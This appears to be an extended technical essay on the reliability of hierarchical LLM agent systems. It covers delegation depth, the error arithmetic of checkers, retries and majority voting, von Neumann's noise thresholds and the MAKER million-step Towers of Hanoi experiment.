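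He then compared the cost of a single agent with that of a two-level tree. A single agent that rereads its whole history at every step should use input tokens in proportion to the square of the number of steps. In practice, the exponent was 1.39, because the agents compact their histories. A tree's cost grows more slowly still, so a two-level tree can process more findings for the same money. The two designs break even at the budget a single agent would need to process 403 findings. A two-level tree could process about 1,040 findings on that budget, just enough to offset the losses from the extra report and brief. On a smaller budget, a single agent delivers more per token.

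The crossover matters only if the extra sources exist and are worth reading. A task with only 400 relevant documents gains nothing from the ability to read 1,040. The calculation also leaves out output tokens and waiting time. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests delegating at a much smaller scale, when a task involves ten or more files or at least three independent pieces of work.

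Depending on the estimates of cost and μ, the cost model implies that between 0.7% and 11.3% of sessions should delegate. The observed rate of 7.8% is within that range, but the range is too wide for this to support the model strongly. When He restored the penalty for errors, using the 4.6% of tool calls that returned an error as the error rate, the crossover fell to 15 findings, which implies that nearly every session should have delegated. To match the observed delegation rate, ε would have to be below about 0.01%. He plausibly concludes that the penalty is too harsh, not that errors are that rare.

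Still, people's habits are poor evidence of which structure is best, because some of the pattern comes from product settings. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that Codex starts subagents only when a user asks, and that by default they can't start their own. The guide site claudefa.st reports that Claude Code didn't allow nested subagents until version 2.1.172.

Models also differ widely in how often they delegate. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where prompts neither required nor prohibited subagents, GLM-5.3 delegated in 74 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 61 and Claude Opus 5 in none. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that Claude models in Claude Code used subagents in at least 96% of trials on questions about code, while Gemini models with a similar tool used them in about 1% or less.

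Agents also don't seem to delegate because their context is filling up. He found that doubling the material already in the context lowered the odds of a first delegation by about 3%. Delegation mostly happened near the start of a session. This may partly be a selection effect, since sessions that have gone a long time without delegating are often ones that never would.

### Experiments that change the depth

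*When to Use Subagents* provides more direct evidence. It ran the same system with different limits on nesting, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and allowing up to four agents in total.

| Levels allowed | Research reports | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single agent) | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| 2 | 55.2 | 71.8 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| 4 | 52.2 | 63.2 |

Adding a second level raised the scores, and allowing more levels lowered them. With caps of three, five and six agents, raising the limit from two levels to three also lowered scores on both benchmarks. These results fit an optimum of two levels, but not the claim that a single agent always delivers the most. On two coding benchmarks, where the steps depend more closely on one another, the second level made little difference. The single agent scored 76.7 and 48.7, and the same two-level system scored 75.5 and 49.2.

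A smaller experiment also found that more nesting lowered scores and increased run time. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested a method in which a model stores a long text as a variable and calls other models on pieces of it. On a task that required combining many entries, letting those models make further calls lowered DeepSeek v3.2's score from 42.1% to 33.7% and Kimi K2's from 60% to 55%. With only 20 questions per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. The increase in time is less likely to be. On a simple search for one phrase, DeepSeek took 89 seconds with one layer of calls and 345 seconds with two.

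*WebSwarm* (2026) found the opposite on web searches. When child agents couldn't delegate further, scores fell on all three benchmarks, from 68.0 to 63.5, from 74.4 to 68.4, and from 58.4 to 55.8. WebSwarm's agents can split a search again after seeing what the web contains, so extra levels may help them find more. He's model can't capture such a benefit, because it takes the N findings as given and counts only how many survive.

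The model also leaves out tasks where the agent above needs only a short answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model with a limited context can solve harder problems if it can recurse deeply, but that with a fixed number of levels it can solve no more than it could by summarizing its own context. The theorem is about what is possible in principle and doesn't account for errors in briefs or reports.

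### What to measure before adding a level

A team can decide on a level without assuming a power law. Suppose the root now reads twenty reports directly, and the team is considering four leads with five workers each. The leads will increase the number of findings that survive if

μ · r(5) · r(4) > r(20),

where μ covers only the additional brief, and r counts only findings that the final result needs. Say a root keeps 85% of the needed findings from twenty reports. If a lead would keep 96% from five reports, the root would keep 97% from the four leads, and 97% of the additional briefs would be right, the product is 90%, so the leads help. If the root already kept 92%, they would hurt.

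A team can measure r by marking the needed findings in the workers' reports and checking which ones appear in the report one level up. They should do this before reading the final result, because a dropped finding can easily look unnecessary in hindsight. Repeating the test with several batch sizes will show the size at which losses begin. The team should also check briefs against the original request, and separate familiar subjects from new ones.

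The team should track wrong findings separately as they move up the tree, and record how many reach the root and how many of those make the result unusable. If leads pass on wrong findings as readily as right ones, another level won't protect the root. Citing sources can make wrong findings easier to filter out. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a research system with a single level of delegation, requires subagents to cite a web page for every important conclusion so that the main agent can check it.

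These records also show when depth is not the problem. If a needed finding is in a worker's report but not in the lead's, the lead left it out, and passing the full report along as a file may work better than changing the tree. If the finding isn't in any worker's report, the fault is in the brief or the worker's research, and removing a level will help only if that removes a faulty brief.

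## Adding checks and retries

Correcting a worker's faulty report requires checking it before the lead uses it, whatever the shape of the tree. The checker can be a program that runs tests, a second model that judges the report, or a person.

Two numbers describe a checker. Recall, q, is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Suppose the workers in the running example produce 1,000 country reports, of which 50 are wrong, and a checker has 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. It rejects 40 of the wrong reports and 95 of the right ones. Of the 865 that pass, ten are wrong, so the chance that a passed report is wrong is

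ε(1 − q) / (ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)(1 − f)) = 0.010/0.865 ≈ 1.2%.

Most of this checker's rejections are mistakes (95 of 135), simply because wrong reports are rare.

A rejection is useful only if it leads to another attempt, because rejecting an answer doesn't repair it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with agents that fix software bugs. With one attempt per bug and no filter, the agents fixed 32.5% of the bugs. When a model judged each fix and discarded those it rated less than 50% likely to be correct, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the filter discarded about 23% of the correct fixes.

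### The error left after one retry

Suppose a rejected report goes back for one more attempt, and the lead accepts the second report unchecked. Anchan and Sen write the remaining error rate as

ε(1 − q) + ε · q · ε_r,

where ε_r is the chance that the retry is wrong, given that the first attempt was wrong and the checker caught it. The first term covers errors that the checker missed, and the second covers errors that it caught but the retry failed to fix. With 80% recall and retries that err 5% of the time, a worker's error rate falls from 5% to 0.010 + 0.002 = 1.2%. The chance that the whole table is right rises from 33% to

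0.988^20 × 0.98^4 × 0.99 ≈ 72%.

This formula assumes that the checker never causes an error. If it raises false alarms, it sends back some correct reports, and some of those come back wrong. This adds (1 − ε) · f · ε_r to the worker's error rate, if these retries err at the same rate as the others. A 10% false alarm rate raises the worker's error rate to 1.7% and lowers the tree's success rate to 65%.

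If every retry errs as often as a first attempt, the worker's chance of being right simplifies to

(1 − ε) · (1 + ε(q − f)).

Checking a worker therefore multiplies the tree's chance of success by 1 + ε(q − f). Without false alarms, this factor is 1.04 per worker, or 2.19 for all twenty. A check helps only if q is greater than f. A checker that rejects 80% of all reports at random has 80% recall, but it doesn't help because it also rejects 80% of the correct reports.

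### Shared causes

If a checker opens the same outdated government page as the worker, it will find that the worker's report matches the page and miss the error. If a fraction c of the worker's failures have causes like this that the checker shares, and it misses all of them but catches a fraction q of the rest, its overall recall is q(1 − c). With q = 0.8 and c = 0.5, recall falls from 80% to 40%. The worker's error rate is then 3.1% instead of 1.2%, and the tree succeeds 49% of the time instead of 72%.

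A retry can also repeat the mistake. If two attempts at the same report have an error correlation of 0.5, the second is wrong 52.5% of the time when the first is wrong. With a checker that shares no causes of error with the worker, the remaining error rate is 0.010 + 0.04 × 0.525, which is again 3.1%. The results match because substituting ε_r = ε + ρ(1 − ε) into the retry formula has the same effect as multiplying the recall by 1 − ρ. If the checker shares causes of error with the worker and the retries are also correlated, the error rate is about 4% and the tree succeeds 40% of the time.

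Retries are often correlated. In data that Iyengar analyzed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, answered 128 maths problems correctly in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. A retry is therefore more likely to help if something changes, such as the source, the model or the brief.

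Measured recall can also be much lower than 80%. Iyengar used eight language models' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems. On average, these judges accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so their recall was 49% and their false alarm rate 7%. With those rates and independent retries, the running example would succeed about 50% of the time. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024, and current judges may do better on answers from current workers.

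### Why repeated attempts stop helping

Instead of accepting the retry unchecked, a lead could keep asking for new reports until one passes. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. If attempts at a given task are independent, the chance of ending with a right answer after at most n attempts is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second factor approaches one as n grows, but more attempts can't raise the probability of success above a/s, the share of passed answers that are right. In the running example, with 80% recall and no false alarms, this limit is 0.95/0.96, or about 99%, for a worker. Unlimited retries would raise the tree's success only from 72% to 74%.

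The ceiling matters more on hard tasks. Suppose an attempt is right 20% of the time, and the checker passes every right answer and 20% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right | Accepted answer is right | Accepted answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% | 26% |
| 5 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 56% | 44% |

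A weak model cannot always match a strong one by retrying until its answer passes a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this for short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used each task's original tests as the checker and a much more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have let them match it.

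They also considered wrong answers that do harm. If a right answer scores 1 and an accepted wrong one scores −4, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. With these scores, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even when computation was free. This is because tasks differ in difficulty. Programs for easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

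Iyengar later confirmed the ceiling and found that, on the same kind of programming task, wrong programs from stronger models passed the tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because Iyengar measured the share of all wrong programs that passed, while Stroebl and colleagues measured wrong programs as a share of those that passed. Suppose a weak model gets 90 of 100 programs wrong and 2% of those pass, while a strong model gets 10 wrong and 30% of those pass. About 15% of the weak model's passed programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

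Upgrading the workers in a tree can therefore lower a checker's recall. On those programming tests, recall was 98.5% when Vicuna-7B was the worker and 69% when GPT-4o was. If the checker gives a score instead of a verdict, adjusting the pass mark may help. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models let through more wrong maths answers from the stronger of two models. When Iyengar reset the mark so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, nine of the 19 did so, which is about what chance would produce.

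The best pass mark also depends on how many attempts the team can make. For the bug-fixing agents, Iyengar's method selected no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Wrongly rejecting a right answer matters less when there are more attempts.

### Two approvals or either one

A system with two checkers needs a rule for when they disagree. The economics paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two such rules in organizations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a hierarchy, which here means a series of approvals rather than a tree of delegated work, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one decision-maker approves it, even if another rejects it.

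Suppose two checkers each have 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and they err independently. If both must approve a report, they pass a wrong one with probability 0.2² = 4% but reject a correct one with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If one approval is enough, they reject a correct report with probability 0.1² = 1% but pass a wrong one with probability 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The table shows the results for 1,000 reports with 50 errors, and then for the running example with one unchecked retry after each rejection.

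| Rule | Wrong reports accepted | Right reports rejected | Retries | Whole table right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10 | 95 | 135 | 65% |
| Both must approve | 2 | 180 | 228 | 70% |
| Either can approve | 18 | 10 | 42 | 61% |

Requiring both approvals works best here because a retried row is usually right. If retries were impossible and a missing row made the table useless, letting either checker approve would be better. A row would then be right and accepted 94% of the time, compared with 77% if both had to approve. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the comparison to committees and weighs both kinds of error against the cost of further evaluations.

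These calculations overstate the benefit of a second checker if both checkers miss the same errors. In Iyengar's maths data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted 51% of wrong answers, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers was proportionally larger, so a slightly larger share of all accepted answers was wrong. Final accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

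Extra judges did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers. With 64 candidate answers per question, accuracy was 4.8 points higher with nine judge calls than with one. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates had predicted a gain of 10.0 points. The forecast was too high because the judges were more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, on easier questions. A team should therefore measure recall and false alarms separately for easy and hard work, as it should with the workers' error rates.

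### Checks that cover several pieces of work

Each check so far has covered one report, but checks can also overlap, so that the result of one helps to interpret the result of another. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, model such a system with the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which recover lost bits from the bits that arrive. They divide a task into subclaims, each either valid or flawed. A worker gives a verdict on one subclaim or abstains. A checker reports whether all the subclaims in a small group are valid, or gives no result. Agents then exchange messages that mark a subclaim as valid, flawed or unresolved.

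One example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Steps 1 and 2 write the numbers as 2k and 2j. Step 3 incorrectly adds them to get 2(k + j + 1) instead of 2(k + j). Step 4 concludes that a number of that form is even, which is valid reasoning on its own. The workers on steps 1 and 2 correctly call them valid, and the workers on steps 3 and 4 abstain. Three checkers cover overlapping groups.

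| Checker | Steps covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | Fail |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | No result (timed out) |
| C | 1, 4 | Pass |

C passed, so both of its steps are valid, including step 4. A failed, so at least one of steps 1, 2 and 3 is flawed. Since steps 1 and 2 are known to be valid, the flaw must be in step 3. This locates the flaw even though the worker assigned to that step gave no answer.

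A pass is more informative than a failure here. It establishes every step in the group at once, while a failure identifies the flaw only if all the other steps are already known to be valid. Small changes can therefore leave the flaw unresolved:

- If A also times out, no working checker covers step 3, so the system needs another checker or a more reliable one.
- If the worker on step 2 also abstains, A's failure could be due to step 2 or step 3. The groups need to change. A new check on steps 1 and 2 alone would pass, which would resolve step 2 and then step 3.
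- If A's message to step 3 gets lost, perhaps because of an incompatible format, the system has found the flaw but can't use the result. More workers or checkers wouldn't fix the format.

In the second case, steps 2 and 3 form a small cluster that never resolves. If step 2 were known to be valid, A's failure would show that the flaw is in step 3. But no working check can establish that step 2 is valid, so further rounds of messages add nothing. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that any steps left unresolved at the end form such a cluster, and that adding a check that can resolve one member of every small cluster eliminates these clusters.

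In large networks, there can also be a sharp threshold for recovery. The textbook case has three checks on every subclaim and six subclaims in every check. Its checks are simpler to analyze than pass-or-fail tests. They report only whether the number of valid subclaims is odd or even, so a check can resolve a subclaim exactly when it knows the other five. Let A be the share of workers that abstain, and x the chance that a subclaim is still unresolved when one of its checks needs it. If the checkers and messages never fail, the next round gives

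x(next) = A · (1 − (1 − x)^5)².

The subclaim stays unresolved only if its worker abstained and neither of its other two checks could resolve it. If we start from x = A and repeat the calculation, x falls to zero when A is below about 0.43. When 40% of workers abstain, almost every subclaim is eventually resolved, but at 45% the process stalls with about 32% of subclaims unresolved. Pass-or-fail checks generally leave some subclaims unresolved even when no checker or message fails.

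The formula assumes that checks rarely form short loops, in which the same few subclaims appear together repeatedly. In simulations, networks with many short loops left up to 4.7 times as many subclaims unresolved as the formula predicted. The share left unresolved also depends on where failures occur. With 40% of workers abstaining in the textbook network, 14.6% of subclaims were unresolved when each checker had a 10% chance of giving no result, compared with 33.2% when each message had a 10% chance of being lost.

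The theory assumes that failures are independent. It covers abstentions, missing results and lost messages, but not confident wrong answers. If the flaw in the proof were in step 2 but that step's worker confidently called it valid, A would still fail, and the network would wrongly place the flaw in step 3. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik advise auditing a sample of the verdicts and using the theory only if the share of wrong verdicts is negligible compared with the target reliability. That share may be negligible for a program that verifies formal proofs, but not for workers that are silently wrong 5% of the time or judges that accept half of all wrong answers.

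### Where to put the first check

If all checks require the same resources and have the same recall, the first check should go to the agent with the highest error rate, because a check multiplies the probability of success by 1 + ε(q − f), where ε is the agent's error rate, q is the check's recall and f is its false-alarm rate. With 80% recall and no false alarms, the factor is 1.04 for one worker's report, 1.016 for one lead's merging and 1.008 for the root's. Within a long run, errors are often most common near the end, so Anchan and Sen recommend checking late steps first, or the last steps before each handoff.

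A check on a finished regional report covers the work of six agents, and about 24% of those reports are wrong. The table compares the options, assuming that the checker catches 80% of wrong results wherever it is used and that a rejection means repeating all the work behind the rejected result.

| What is checked | Checks per task | Extra agent runs, on average | Whole table right |
|---|---|---|---|
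| Each worker's report | 20 | 0.8 | 72% |
| Each finished regional report | 4 | 4.6 | 66% |
| The finished table | 1 | 13.5 | 50% |

Checking regional reports instead of country reports takes a fifth as many checks and lowers success by only six percentage points. But finding one wrong country among five is probably harder than judging a single country. If recall on regional reports were 50%, success would fall to 52%, so choosing between the two requires measuring recall at each level. The checker should also see the original request, because it can't catch a mistake in the brief if it compares the report only with the brief.

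Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context will share fewer of the worker's causes of failure than the worker does when it checks its own output. This is plausible but untested, and they propose testing it by running the same checking prompt on the same outputs, once in a fresh context and once in the worker's own. They also point out that checks and retries use tokens the worker could have used for its first attempt, so with a fixed token budget a check can do more harm than good.

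### How a useless checker shows itself

A checker that approves everything is easy to spot. If 5% of reports are wrong, a checker with 80% recall should reject at least 4% of all reports, and the chance that it approves 200 in a row is about 0.03%. A checker that rejects reports at random is harder to notice, because its log contains many rejections, some of them correct. If it rejects 30% of all reports, it causes six extra worker runs per table, while the chance of success stays at 33%. To detect random rejection, a team has to grade a sample of both passed and rejected reports and compare q with f.

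Wrong reports are scarce, and at a 5% error rate, collecting 20 of them takes about 400 graded reports. Planting errors takes less grading, but it may overstate the checker's recall, because planted errors may be easier to catch and don't come from the causes that mislead the worker. Even 20 real errors can be enough to show that a checker is poor. If it passes all 20, the 95% upper limit on its recall is about 14%. If it catches 18 of 20 planted errors but only 5 of 20 real ones, it probably makes the same mistakes as the worker, and giving it a different source from the worker's is more likely to help than making it stricter.

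## Repeating work and taking a vote

A lead without a checker can catch some errors by giving the same subtask to several workers and accepting the answer that most of them return. This helps less when the workers make the same mistakes. The calculations below assume that each worker errs independently of the others. Workers that are copies of one model share some of their mistakes, so the results are best cases.

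### How a majority reduces error

Suppose three workers research the same country, each with error rate ε, and software accepts any answer that at least two of them give. The chance that two particular workers are wrong and the third is right is ε²(1 − ε), and there are three such pairs. The chance that all three are wrong is ε³. In the worst case, where wrong workers always give the same wrong answer, the vote is wrong with probability

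3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε at 5%, this is 0.725%. If every country in the running example goes to three workers, the chance that the whole table is right rises from 33% to

0.99275^20 × 0.98^4 × 0.99 ≈ 79%.

For any odd number of copies n, the formula is

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(n − j), for j from (n + 1)/2 to n.

A vote of nine workers fails if five or more are wrong. If each worker errs 20% of the time, the chances of exactly five, six and seven wrong votes are 1.65%, 0.28% and 0.03%, for a total failure rate of 1.96%. In the table below, workers again err 5% of the time.

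| Copies per country | Worker runs | Error per country | Whole table right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 33% |
| 3 | 60 | 0.725% | 79% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.116% | 89% |
| 9 | 180 | 0.003% | 91% |

Going from five copies to nine adds 80 worker runs but raises the success rate by only two percentage points, because mistakes by the leads and the root cap it at 91%.

A vote of three beats a single worker only if ε is below one half, since 3ε² − 2ε³ < ε simplifies to (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) > 0. Condorcet's jury theorem has the same condition: adding independent voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, with its accuracy approaching 100%, and more likely to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. With ε at 60%, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time and a vote of nine 73%. The condition applies to each subtask separately. A worker that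 errs 5% of the time on average may still be wrong more often than right on a few countries, and extra votes would make those rows worse.

### Answers that can be wrong in many ways

A plurality vote picks the most common answer. When the answer is a date or the size of a fine, workers that are wrong may give different answers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Suppose each worker is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With three such workers, the right answer gets at least two votes 35% of the time. Another 36% of the time, all three answers differ and one is right, so choosing one at random gives the right answer in a third of those cases. The plurality vote is therefore right 47% of the time. With only one possible wrong answer, voting would lower accuracy from 40% to 35%.

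*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) proves a similar result for circuits whose signals can take q values, assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong values. As the number of inputs to each vote grows, the error rate that the circuit can tolerate approaches (q − 1)/q, which is 50% for two values and 80% for five. Agents' errors are rarely spread so evenly, because several workers may well find the same out-of-date page.

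With many votes, the outcome depends on the gap between how often workers give the right answer and how often they give the most common wrong one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of this gap. If the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3, plurality voting needs roughly 100 times as many votes.

Software also has to recognize when two answers are the same. *The Six Sigma Agent* converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers whose lists are similar enough. This puts "$5M" and "$5,000,000" together, but it could merge two long reports that differ in one crucial figure. For country reports, it is probably safer to have workers fill in fixed fields and to take a vote on each field.

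A group of answers can easily contain the right one without a vote selecting it. If nine workers are each right 20% of the time, at least one of them is right 87% of the time, but a majority of them are right only 2% of the time. A plurality vote can do better than 2% if the wrong answers are scattered, but getting close to 87% requires a checker that recognizes the right answer. With two workers, a vote can't settle a disagreement, because each answer has one vote.

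### Where in the tree to vote

Instead of repeating each country report, the company could repeat each region's work, or run the whole tree three times and compare the finished tables. All three options use 60 worker runs. In the table, we assume that software compares the copies without error and chooses one at random if all three differ.

| What is repeated three times | Agent runs | Success if wrong copies agree | Success if wrong copies all differ |
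|---|---|---|---|
| Each country report | 65 | 79% | 83% |
| Each regional report | 73 | 52% | 64% |
| The finished table | 75 | 25% | 40% |

Voting on small pieces works much better than voting on finished tables. A single country report is right 95% of the time, but a finished table is right only 33% of the time, which is below Condorcet's threshold of 50%. If the wrong tables agree, voting on finished tables is less accurate than running the tree once.

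Passing only majority answers up the tree can also lose information. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, consider nine workers that answer the same yes-or-no question, each with a 20% error rate. If the root counts all nine votes, it is wrong 1.96% of the time. If three leads each collect three votes and pass up only the majority answer, the root is wrong 3.02% of the time.

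The difference comes from how the wrong votes are divided among the leads. If four workers are wrong, two under one lead and two under another, both leads report the wrong answer, and the root accepts it although five of the nine workers were right. Of the 512 possible patterns of votes, 27 have this form. In another 27, five workers are wrong but the root still accepts the right answer. But each pattern with four wrong votes is four times as likely as one with five, so the leads overturn a right majority more often than they correct a wrong one.

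The error rate returns to 1.96% if each lead passes up its number of yes votes instead of a verdict, because the root can then add the three counts to get the total. The root still receives three messages instead of nine. Leads that merge free-text reports could do something similar by recording how many workers supported each finding.

The vote counts also show which answers most need checking. An answer that wins five to four is much more likely to be wrong than one that wins nine to nothing. In the same model, sending only the five-to-four votes to a checker that errs 2% of the time requires checking 8.3% of cases and lowers the error rate from 1.96% to 0.47%. This works because the workers err independently. Workers who share bad evidence can agree unanimously on a wrong answer, which this check would miss.

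### When the voter also makes mistakes

The models so far assume that the vote itself is free of error. That is reasonable when software counts identical answers, but less so when a language model compares long reports. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) analysed how a machine or a nervous system could compute reliably when every component sometimes fails, including the components that correct errors. His lectures on the problem, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, appeared in print in 1956.

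Von Neumann's components take a few yes-or-no signals and produce one. An output can't be more reliable than the last component that produces it. He considered three identical machines that receive the same input and send their outputs to a majority component, which gives the opposite of the correct majority with probability ε. If each machine is wrong with probability η, the result is wrong with probability

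η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Suppose the system repeats this stage many times, with three copies of each result going into the next vote. If ε is below 1/6 and the machines start out right more than half the time, the error rate settles at a stable level, which is about 1.03% for ε = 1% and about 11% for ε = 8%. If ε is 1/6 or more, each stage moves the result closer to a coin toss.

The figure of 1/6 comes from the case where η is close to one half. A perfect vote of three multiplies a small advantage over a coin toss by 1.5, and the component's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is greater than one, which requires ε < 1/6.

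A useful machine must also combine different signals, which adds errors that the votes must remove. With both combining and voting steps, von Neumann's first construction worked only for ε below 0.73%. Each extra step in the longest chain also roughly tripled the number of components, which he considered impractical. He then proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines, with regular votes among them, which can make the final error rate as low as desired. According to Tan and colleagues, the number of components per operation then needs to grow only logarithmically with the size of the computation.

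Later work found the exact limits for circuits shaped like trees. Hajek and Weller, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that 1/6 is the limit for components with three inputs. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended this to any odd number of inputs k:

β = 1/2 − 2^(k − 2) / (k · C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)).

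This gives 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 29.7% for nine. Unger (2007) proved in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that the limit for two inputs is about 8.9%. If every component errs at least this often, no tree-shaped circuit design can compute every function reliably.

An error rate below one sixth for each agent does not guarantee that a tree of agents is safe. The designer of a circuit can supply the same input in many places, but the workers in an ordinary task tree each contribute a different part. Von Neumann shows that with three redundant inputs, the output's error rate is at most ε + 3η², which can be lower than η. With three different inputs, the bound is ε + 3η, so errors accumulate.

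In the running example, a lead that errs 2% of the time and has five workers researching different countries produces a wrong report 24% of the time. If all five workers researched the same country and the lead took the majority answer, the report would be wrong only 2.1% of the time. A task tree therefore has no safe error rate unless it includes redundant work.

### A million steps without an error

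Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, added redundancy at every step of a very long task. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 errors in total.

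MAKER assigns each agent a single move. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Software collects answers from fresh agents until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next step.

To calculate how often this vote is right, suppose that each agent gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins:

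P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For s steps that must all be right, the chance of success is

P(all right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

This rule uses votes more efficiently than a fixed majority. For workers that err 5% of the time, requiring a lead of two gives an error rate of 0.28% and takes 2.2 votes on average. A majority of three that stops when the first two workers agree takes 2.1 votes on average, but its error rate is 0.725%. In the running example, the lead-of-two rule would raise the chance of a fully correct table to 86% and take about 44 worker runs.

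At an error rate of one in 1,000, a required lead of two would give the million-move puzzle a 35% chance of success, and a lead of three would give it 99.9%. Each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds of being right by 999, so it compensates for a task almost a thousand times as long. To have a 95% chance of success, a million steps need k = 3, a billion need k = 4 and a trillion need k = 5. In general, for a target success probability t,

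k = ⌈ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a fixed p above one half, k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to s · ln s. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, no method can avoid this logarithmic factor if it only samples answers at each step and never learns whether they are right. A perfect checker at every step would remove it.

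Keeping the cost down depends on giving each agent a small step. An agent that handles several moves casts a correct vote only if every move is right, which becomes less likely as the number of moves grows. With a 1% error rate per move, the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that giving each agent 100 moves would about double the cost of the million-step task, and giving each agent 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

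Before counting votes, MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks another agent. Responses above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. This policy suits tasks where another attempt takes few resources and bad formatting is a sign of confusion. In Anchan and Sen's arithmetic test, by contrast, most responses that lacked the required answer line still had the right number.

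For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move but would have cost more overall. With k set to three, the system made at least three calls per move, or over 3.1 million in total, and completed the puzzle without an error. Nearly every move was decided within a few rounds of voting, but one took 18. The paper reproduces two wrong answers to that move, and in both the agent mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

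That move is a reason to doubt that repeated attempts fail independently. Before the run, the researchers had tried the model twice on each of 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But that test was too small to rule out a modest correlation between errors. At an error rate of one in 1,000, we would expect only 0.01 such moves if errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, we would expect about one, and there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none. The full run is much better evidence that voting could overcome the shared errors on this task.

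Several features of the puzzle made this possible:

- The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the agents had to follow instructions but not plan.
- A short description of the position held everything the next agent needed, so handoffs lost nothing.
- Each step had one right answer, which software could match exactly.
- The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, and the researchers could measure it in advance because they knew the right moves.

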